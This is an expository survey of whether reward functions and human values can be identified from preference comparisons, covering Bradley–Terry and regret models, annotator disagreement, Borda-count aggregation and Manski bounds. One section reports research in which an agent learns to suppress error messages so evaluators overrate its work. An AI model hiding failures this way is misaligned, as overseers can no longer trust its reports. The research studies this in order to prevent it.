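Another part of the argument does not need the conjecture. Reversing both the reasonable planner and its reward function leaves behaviour unchanged, because the new planner does whatever the old one would do with the opposite reward. This lengthens the description by a few bits at most. If it adds 5 bits, the prior odds are 32 to 1 for the original over its opposite, and no observation of behaviour will change them. Those odds depend on how the description language happens to encode a minus sign, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

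Physicists face a similar problem in principle, since they could explain everything that happens with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. But they can often test rival laws by creating conditions that have never occurred. Armstrong and Mindermann's system already has a full description of what the person would do under all conditions, so observing more behavior can't show which part of the explanation is the values it should serve.

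Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann find that penalizing slow programs does not rule out the three degenerate explanations, although for two of them this holds only if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but would allow mixtures of them.

### What has to be assumed

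Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly, which behaviour alone can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

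$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

so it has no value until someone chooses a prior $P(p)$ over planners. Asking the person doesn't avoid this. If Alice says she wants money, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and it helps only if the analyst assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think that inferring values from choices is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The two researchers hope that a small set of such assumptions would make it possible to infer values from data.

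In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose resource rationality as a candidate. It treats apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and computing power. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A prior over planners based on this idea would give very little weight to the anti-optimiser, who would need as much skill to fail every time as to succeed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that resource rationality "may avoid" the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases as good solutions in the environments where people evolved. They judged it extremely difficult to carry out, and pointed out that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality is still a normative assumption, though psychologists can partly test it.

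Economists make a comparable assumption about beliefs. Someone who carries an umbrella might hate getting wet or might overestimate the chance of rain. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and attribute whatever those beliefs don't explain to preferences. When the reward is obvious, they can infer beliefs instead. A tennis player serving wants to win the game, so researchers can infer what the player believes about the chances of each serve if they place some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

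Stronger assumptions about how people choose let the data reveal more about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If the analyst assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero over time, their behaviour reveals the best action in each state but, in general, nothing about how the other actions compare. If the analyst assumes noisy choices of the Bradley–Terry kind, the error in the estimated reward has an upper limit that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But someone can follow that rule exactly only if they already know the value of every action, which is an odd assumption to make about a learner. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tries to learn more about users' biases by intervening. It adapts techniques for corrupting a learner's rewards into a diagnostic test for use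 on people who learn more from good news than from bad.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Developers usually know something about how evaluators choose, so the practical danger is often one wrong assumption in an otherwise roughly correct model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Bradley–Terry rule and drop only the assumption that evaluators see everything an AI agent does. An evaluator who sees only part of it forms a belief about what really happened and compares the expected returns under that belief. Standard training treats these choices as if they were about what really happened, so it favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

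In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages from the second installation. Suppose that skipping this installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6. When the second program is missing from the log, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The log then looks worth −1.2, which is better than a visible failure, so training rewards the agent for hiding its errors. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, the same log would look worth −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure, so training would no longer reward hiding errors.

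Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Suspicion can also lead to worse outcomes. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tiresome to read. The agent learns to skip the installation if the evaluator takes an empty log to mean success, and to produce the detailed log if the evaluator takes an empty one to mean that the agent did nothing. Lang and colleagues call the second behavior overjustification, because the agent makes the outcome worse to prove that it did well. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must involve deceptive inflation,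 overjustification or both.

Developers could instead model what evaluators believe. Theorem 5.2 describes what developers still cannot identify when they know these beliefs exactly. Suppose the log reports a successful installation, and the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent used normal logging and a 10% chance that it suppressed errors. From the evaluator's choices, developers can infer only the average value of the two cases, say 5. Both could be worth 5, or the normal case could be worth 4 and the suppressed one 14, since $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 14 = 5$. The second possibility would again lead the agent to hide errors. A change to the return function is undetectable if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under every belief the evaluator forms. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best.

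In the example with detailed logging, no such change is possible, so the choices identify every return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that in such cases, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They tested the approach with simulated evaluators in four versions of the two examples. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four, while standard training never found it. In one of those three, ambiguity remains in theory, and they attribute the success to luck.

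The simulations had the evaluators' beliefs built in. Real developers would have to estimate these beliefs, which can differ between evaluators. In complex environments, evaluators don't form beliefs about everything that happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them, or letting evaluators question the agent about what it did.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

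Even an evaluator who sees everything may be answering a different question from the one that the analyst has in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two rules for choosing between short clips of behaviour. Under the standard rule, people compare the rewards collected during each clip. Under the alternative, they compare regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

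$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the return that perfect play would earn from that point on.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the standard rule predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and the second has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$, so the regret rule predicts that 98% of people will choose the first. If people follow the regret rule but the analyst assumes the standard one, the analyst will conclude that the total reward is 4 higher in the first clip than in the second, although the two totals are equal.

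Choices based on regret also identify more of what an agent needs to know. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine which policies are optimal, even if people never err and the analyst doesn't know the discount factor. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips that people rank highest contain only optimal actions. Choices based on summed reward don't guarantee this, since comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward. In the van example, adding 2 to every reward would make it best to avoid the destination for as long as possible, but only people who compare regret would change their choices.

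To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game with known rewards. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. After removing participants who misunderstood the game or were too inattentive, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured each rule's average error in predicting the choices, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69 and lower is better. Summed reward scored 0.62, which means it typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 54%. Regret scored 0.57, which corresponds to about 57%. Regret predicted the choices better, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

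The less accurate rule did not always lead to worse behaviour. With about 180 comparisons or more, reward functions learned under either rule always produced near-optimal play. With about 90 or fewer, those learned under the regret rule did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward rule. Without them, the reward functions learned under that rule produced worse than random play. The regret rule assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

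### Teaching people to follow the model

If analysts can't find out which rule people follow, they could try asking people to follow a particular one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret while people chose, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or which reflected better decision-making (for regret). They measured whether each rule predicted choices better in the group they had steered towards it than in a control group.

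| Intervention | Participants | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 for summed reward, 43 for regret, 42 controls | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 per group | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 per group | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
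| Changing the question | 9 per group | Significant (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Displaying the numbers works only if the developer already knows the rewards, so it can't be used to discover them. Training and rewording are practical, but their effects were less reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. In a further experiment with 10 people per group, they added tunnels that sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Neither reworded question significantly shifted people towards its intended rule. The one meant to make people consider where the van ended up significantly shifted them towards regret instead.

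Following a known rule more closely does not always improve the learned reward. People trained to use summed reward did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what summed reward can identify. They suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, since judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

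These experiments could measure conformity because the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards. A developer who wants to learn people's own values can't check this way whether training has worked. The choice of rule also matters less for most current chatbot preference data, which concern single responses, than it would for long tasks.

### When preferences are not the whole of values

All these approaches assume that some reward function describes the person correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If the person did regard them as equal, a small bonus for moving would settle the choice, but it may not. A reward function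 can't represent this, because it must give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

People still have to choose, and a dataset records their choice like any other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes research on how they choose. They first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then pick among these by some other criterion, often partly at random.

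If the second stage is a coin toss, enough data can expose the gap. Suppose a person chooses evenly between A and B, and chooses an improved version of A over the original 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they should also choose the improved version over B 73% of the time. If they still choose evenly between the improved version and B, no reward function fits all three results. But if someone who can't decide between a kind answer and a frank one always takes the shorter, their choices may be consistent. A reward model fitted to those choices will assign value to brevity, even though the person used length only when they could not decide.

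An identified set does not solve this problem. In the emigration example, the set might contain some reward functions that favour staying and others that favour leaving. An analyst would normally conclude that the person has a preference that the data do not reveal. If the person has none, every function in the set is wrong about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that allow for gaps, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities for each option. Unlike a bound from partial identification, such a range describes the person's own indecision, which better data would not remove.

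Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty. Two annotators might both prefer an answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is modest, and then disagree about a true but boastful answer. A reward function fitted to their earlier choices is little help in predicting which new answers each would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each concept, weigh the results against one another where they can, and then choose. They accept that choices alone may reveal too little about these concepts, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned from text about how people use such words. That knowledge comes from other people's writing, so applying it to a particular annotator assumes that the annotator means the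 same things by those words.

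## What do pooled comparisons reveal when people disagree?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and train the reward model without information about who made each choice. Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but their reward functions differ. Suppose also that the developer assigns comparisons at random, so the people who compare A with B are typical of the whole group. (Traits that affect both people's values and which questions they answer cause further problems.) Even with unlimited data of this kind, an analyst can't tell which option has the higher average reward, or whether the annotators' values differ at all.

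### The share who choose each option

For every pair in the dataset, the analyst learns what share of people choose A over B. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from these shares because comparison data contain them regardless of how the choices came about.

Often no single reward function can reproduce the share of people who choose each option over another. In a population where everyone always chooses the option they prefer, half might rank A above B above C, 10% A above C above B, and 40% B above C above A. Then 60% would choose A over B, and 90% would choose B over C. A reward function that fits those two shares under Bradley–Terry implies that 93% would choose A over C, but only 60% would.

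Developers fit one reward function anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit brings the predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. If each pair appears equally often in this example, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Share who choose the first option | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
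|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 46% |
| A or C | 60% | 74% |
| B or C | 90% | 76% |

The fitted rewards put B first, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

### A fitted reward ranks options by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this result. Its Theorem 3.1 states that a single fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, the average chance that an option is chosen over the alternatives. In the example, B has the highest Borda count at 65% (the average of 40% and 90%), followed by A at 60% and C at 25%.

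The proof relies on a condition that holds at the best fit. For each option $a$, the predicted wins against all the other options must add up to the observed wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward and $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $c$. If the two sums differed, changing the score of $a$ would improve the fit. For A in the table, the predicted shares (46% and 74%) and the observed shares (60% and 60%) both add up to 120%. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it also has a higher observed total, which means a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

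An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up using Borda count, an old voting rule, even when they mean to take no position on how to combine people's preferences. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. In the example, people who rank A first could put A ahead of B by falsely saying that they prefer C to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. If two people rank an option first, it therefore gets the same credit from each, even if one desperately needs it and the other only mildly prefers it. They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If 80% of users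 lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2, but training still teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard training gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. This isn't always a disadvantage, since a chatbot that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

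The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes and how often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even though nobody's preferences change. More data would not help, because the example already uses the exact share of people who prefer each response in a pair.

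Shirali and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. They calculated the comparisons from the survey responses rather than collecting them from people, assuming a standard model of choice and a single reward function for each political group.

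### Why the average reward remains unknown

A developer who has to train one chatbot for everyone might want to maximise the average reward instead. Shirali and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that each person's choices identify their rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible rule for combining rewards should not depend on these constants. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person fails this test. Suppose one person values A at 3 and B at 1, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. The worst-off person gets 0 from A and 1 from B, so the rule selects B. If we add 10 to both of the second person's rewards, the worst-off person gets 3 from A and 1 from B, so the rule selects A even though nobody's choices have changed. The average favours A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass the test. They add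 that society should choose the weights, and might want to give disadvantaged people more.

But pooled comparisons do not identify the average. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B. Everyone might favour A by 0.41. Alternatively, three quarters of people might favour A by 1.384 and choose it 80% of the time, while the other quarter favour B by 6.907 and choose A once in a thousand times. The share who choose A is then

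$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.001 \approx 0.60$$

and the average difference in reward is

$$0.75 \times 1.384 - 0.25 \times 6.907 \approx -0.69$$

So A has the higher average reward in one case and B in the other, and the pooled choices are the same.

Without a cap on rewards, the average can be any number, because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. Making a large reward difference even larger barely changes how often people choose an option. If the quarter who favour B do so by 100 instead of 6.907, they choose A slightly less often. A tiny change in the other group's rewards makes up for this, and the average falls to about −24. If instead half the population favours A by 100 and the other half favours B by 1.386, the share who choose A is still 60%, but the average is about 49.

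Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data when people never choose the option they value less (Theorem 3.4). Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous curve relating rewards to choices (Proposition 5.1). Fitted rewards can still rank options correctly in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average reward give the same ranking when people's departures from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. The rankings differ in the grant example because low-income students depart from the average far more on the grant than on other topics.

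A good fit does not show that the ranking is right, either. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups compare summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, while short and long summaries split evenly. A single reward function that scores medium summaries 0.013 above the others reproduces all three win rates exactly, so an analyst would conclude that people barely care about length.

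Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably measure how much people's rewards vary (Proposition 5.2). Most methods in practical use are of this kind.

An analyst can still estimate the variation by assuming what form it takes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. They tested the models on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When they combined the two without labels, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the combined data mixed different criteria.

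An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data also preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead used a value near the bottom of each answer's estimated score distribution, the rate fell to 13% with their best version. The labels came from real people, but much of the known disagreement arose because those people had different instructions. The method can flag answers that people may judge differently, but the amount of variation it estimates depends on the assumed form of the distribution.

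### What a 60/40 split can mean

People may split on a comparison because they have different values, but everyone might also be equally unsure, or many might have no preference and pick an answer because the form requires one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which combinations of these explanations fit a given split, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

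For a particular question, let $m$ be the chance that a person prefers A minus the chance that they prefer B, and let $a$ be the chance that they have no preference either way. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for the population:

- The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the average of $m$.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ between people. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however noisy their answers are.
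- The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the average of $a$. It includes ties, refusals, and cases where a person finds the options incomparable.

They assume that people with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. The share who choose A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so a share of 60% gives an aggregate preference of 0.2. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

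For a 60/40 split, non-binary mass can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and persistent disagreement anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Their sum can't exceed 0.96, so if half of all responses are non-binary, persistent disagreement is at most 0.46.

The limits follow from the fact that a person with no preference half the time can't lean towards either option by more than 0.5. In general, $m$ lies between $-(1-a)$ and $1-a$. Averaging over people gives the limit on $\alpha$. Because $m^2$ is never larger than the size of $m$, the average of $m^2$ is at most $1-\alpha$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the limit on $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point within the limits (Theorem 3.1), so no better method could narrow the set without more data or assumptions. Four very different populations produce the same 60/40 split:

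| Population | Persistent disagreement | Non-binary mass |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.8 |

These populations call for different responses. A developer might average out the noise if everyone is alike, personalise the chatbot if people firmly disagree, and ask a clearer question if most people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that if two populations produce the same split, every test that uses anonymous choices to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

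Assuming that people with no preference choose as if by a fair coin flip makes the data look more informative than they may be. Suppose 80% of people have no preference but choose A 75% of the time because it is shorter, while the other 20% always choose B. Then 60% of people choose A, although everyone who has a preference prefers B.

Saravanan and colleagues note that persistent disagreement could also come from annotators consistently interpreting the instructions in different ways, rather than from different values.

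### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question to the same people separates lasting differences between them from noise. In a 60/40 split, two randomly chosen people disagree with each other $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time. If everyone has the same tendencies, people also disagree with their own earlier answers 48% of the time. If everyone has a fixed opinion, they never do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement:

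$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose people contradict their earlier answer 20% of the time. Then

$$\tau = 2 \times (0.48 - 0.20) = 0.56$$

The joint limit also lowers the upper bound on non-binary mass from 0.8 to $0.96 - 0.56 = 0.40$.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tendencies are fixed, but people may remember what they said. If everyone has the same tendencies but half of them repeat their earlier answer, the rate of self-contradiction falls from 48% to 24%. The formula then gives a persistent disagreement of 0.48 when the true figure is zero. Waiting longer between the questions would reduce this problem, but people might change their minds in the meantime.

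Asking each person to make the same comparison twice can distinguish the two populations in the 60/40 example, whose average rewards were 0.41 and −0.69. People would contradict themselves 48% of the time if everyone favoured A by 0.41, but only 24% of the time if a quarter of them strongly favoured B. Repeating the comparison still doesn't identify the average reward. People in that quarter almost never choose A whether they favour B by 6.907 or by 100, so the contradiction rate stays at about 24% while the average falls from −0.69 to −24.

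Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to correct direct preference optimisation. They estimate how much people's choice probabilities vary and use this to approximate the variance of their rewards. In a simulation with three types of annotators, the corrected policy moved closer to the one that maximises average reward. The approximation works best when differences in reward are small. In the population where a quarter strongly favour B, the true variance is about 12.9, but the approximation gives about 2.4 even if the analyst knows the average.

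Developers can learn the policy that maximises average reward if they have much more information about annotators. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of each type answers every question, and the types are equally common. They use only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one of two types favours A by 2 and the other favours B by 1. Both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time, a ratio of $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.72. The logarithm of this ratio is 1, which is the sum of the two differences in reward (2 and −1), and half of that is the average difference, 0.5 in favour of A.

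This method wastes a lot of data, since these two types disagree in 68% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that always finds the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree (Theorem 6.2). If developers know each annotator's type, they can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

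The method was tested on real chatbot conversations with simulated annotators, who judged only length. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. But the simulation redrew the annotators' answers until they agreed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a fixed dataset, most of which would have to be discarded.

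### Letting people abstain

If people can decline to choose, the analyst can measure non-binary mass directly. Suppose 50% of people abstain, 35% choose A and 15% choose B. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\mu$ is $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.2$. Persistent disagreement is still unknown, though it can't exceed 0.46. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and abstention together determine all three quantities. This assumes that people abstain exactly when they have no preference, and not to finish quickly.

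They tested this with simulated data in which single forced choices contained no information about the right response. Repeats alone or abstention alone identified some cases, and only the combination reliably identified all of them. For 95% confidence of responding correctly to one question, when $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least 0.1 away from the developer's cut-offs, their theoretical guarantee requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with an option to abstain. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the simulation used far fewer. But most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair, so developers would have to combine information across questions, which requires further assumptions.

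An abstention doesn't reveal why the person abstained. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say either that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable. The researchers treat incomparability as a conflict between objectives and give each objective its own score, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. But people may also answer "incomparable" because the question is unclear, and the model doesn't distinguish these cases. The model is also harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

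### Choosing among three answers

Developers can also learn how people differ by asking each person only once. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that asking each person to pick the best of three responses can be enough. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness, with weights that differ between people.

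When people compare only two responses at a time, opposing preferences can cancel out in the pooled data. Suppose half of all people like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Every pooled comparison then splits 50/50, however strong these preferences are, just as it would if nobody cared about length. But if people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, those with strong preferences mostly choose the short or the long one. If the three answers have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for one group and 4, 2 and 0 for the other, about 44% of people choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third.

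The algebra shows what the third option adds. Let $w$ be a person's weight on a feature, and suppose A has slightly more of the feature than B, by an amount $x$. The share who choose A over B is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]\,x}{4} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^3]\,x^3}{48} + \dots$$

This series contains only odd powers of $w$, so it doesn't include the average of $w^2$, which is needed to calculate the variance. If people instead choose between A and two copies of B, the share who choose A includes the term $\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,x^2/27$.

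The series also shows that if rewards are weighted sums of features, pairwise choices can reveal the average weight, as long as some responses are nearly alike. Suppose the differences of 1.384 and −6.907 in the 60/40 example come from a single feature, and the developer finds two responses that differ only a tenth as much. The share who choose A falls from 60% to about 48%, which shows that the average weight on the feature is negative. With unrestricted rewards, the analyst couldn't use one pair of responses to learn about another in this way.

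Chidambaram and colleagues take their main result, Theorem 4.2, from work on consumer choice by Fox and colleagues (2012). If infinitely many people each choose once among three or more responses, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. This requires that people follow the logistic rule and that extreme weights be rare enough. The responses must also vary in every feature, including by very small amounts, and people's weights must be unrelated to the responses they see. The choices then identify the average reward too, because it follows from the average weights.

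Alternatively, developers could ask each person to make many varied comparisons between two responses. This can identify that person's weights, but developers need at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and they must know how likely the person is to choose each response in every comparison. Modern reward models use so many features that Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

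One experiment tested choices among three options with simulated annotators who had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice, and a training method sorted the annotators into groups and trained a model for each group. For the opposed personalities, the best model predicted preferences with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, and with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the remaining personality, three-way choices did slightly worse than pairs, at 63% against 65%. When everyone's personality was known and data was plentiful, accuracy was between 71% and 77%. The third option therefore helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but with only one choice per person, most of the gap between the pair-trained models and this higher accuracy remained.

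## How are bounds computed, and what do they assume?

A developer asks a random sample of users whether they prefer response A or response B. Of the people asked, 80% answer, and 60% of those who answer prefer A. The developer wants to know what share of all users prefer A, including those who didn't answer.

### Splitting the known from the unknown

Manski begins such problems by dividing the target into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not. The share of users who prefer A is

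$$P(A) = P(A \mid \text{answers})\,P(\text{answers}) + P(A \mid \text{silent})\,P(\text{silent})$$

With the survey's numbers, this becomes

$$P(A) = 0.60 \times 0.80 + q \times 0.20 = 0.48 + 0.2q$$

where $q$ is the share of silent users who prefer A. The survey contains no information about $q$, so the next step is to let it take every possible value. If no silent user prefers A, the total is 0.48. If they all do, it is 0.68. Every value in between is also possible, so the identified set runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

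The width of this range, 0.20, is the share of people who did not answer. A survey ten times as large would have the same share of people who did not answer, so the range would stay the same. Manski's range of 20% to 59% for the homeless men in Minneapolis comes from the same calculation. Researchers could not find 42 of the 106 men, so the range is about 40 points wide.

The developer can now add assumptions about the silent users one at a time:

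| Assumption about silent users | Possible values of $q$ | Share of all users who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| They favour A no more than respondents do | 0 to 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| They also favour A at most 10 points less | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| They favour A exactly as much | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Statisticians call the last assumption "missing at random" because it means that whether people answer is unrelated to what they prefer. Analysts rely on it, often without saying so, when they drop the people who did not answer and report 60%. A Bayesian would instead put a probability distribution on $q$.

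The same equation shows how much a conclusion depends on the silent users. A majority of all users prefers A unless $q$ is 0.10 or less. A developer who is unwilling to guess $q$ may still be quite sure that more than a tenth of the silent users prefer A, which is enough to conclude that most users do.

These bounds are informative because a share cannot be below 0 or above 1. If the target is an average reward, the silent users' average could be any number, so the analyst has to assume limits on the rewards to get any bounds. If respondents favour A by 0.5 on average and nobody favours either response by more than 2, the average for all users lies between $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0$ and $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$.

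### Stronger assumptions and better data

Manski summarised the choice between these assumptions in 2003 as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. Each assumption in the table implies the ones above it, so nobody can consistently find a lower row more believable than a higher one. The developer cannot work out from the law how much each further assumption reduces credibility, or where to stop.

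Manski (2011) points out in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that analysts should agree on what follows from an assumption but can differ over whether to believe it. Such disagreements tend to last, perhaps indefinitely, when the assumption is nonrefutable, meaning that the available data could never contradict it. Missing at random is nonrefutable in this survey because nobody observes $q$, so an analyst who promises to drop the assumption if it is proved wrong will never have to do so.

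Better data can make the choice easier, as Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. If the developer contacts the silent users again and half of them answer, the range narrows to 0.10 without any new assumption.

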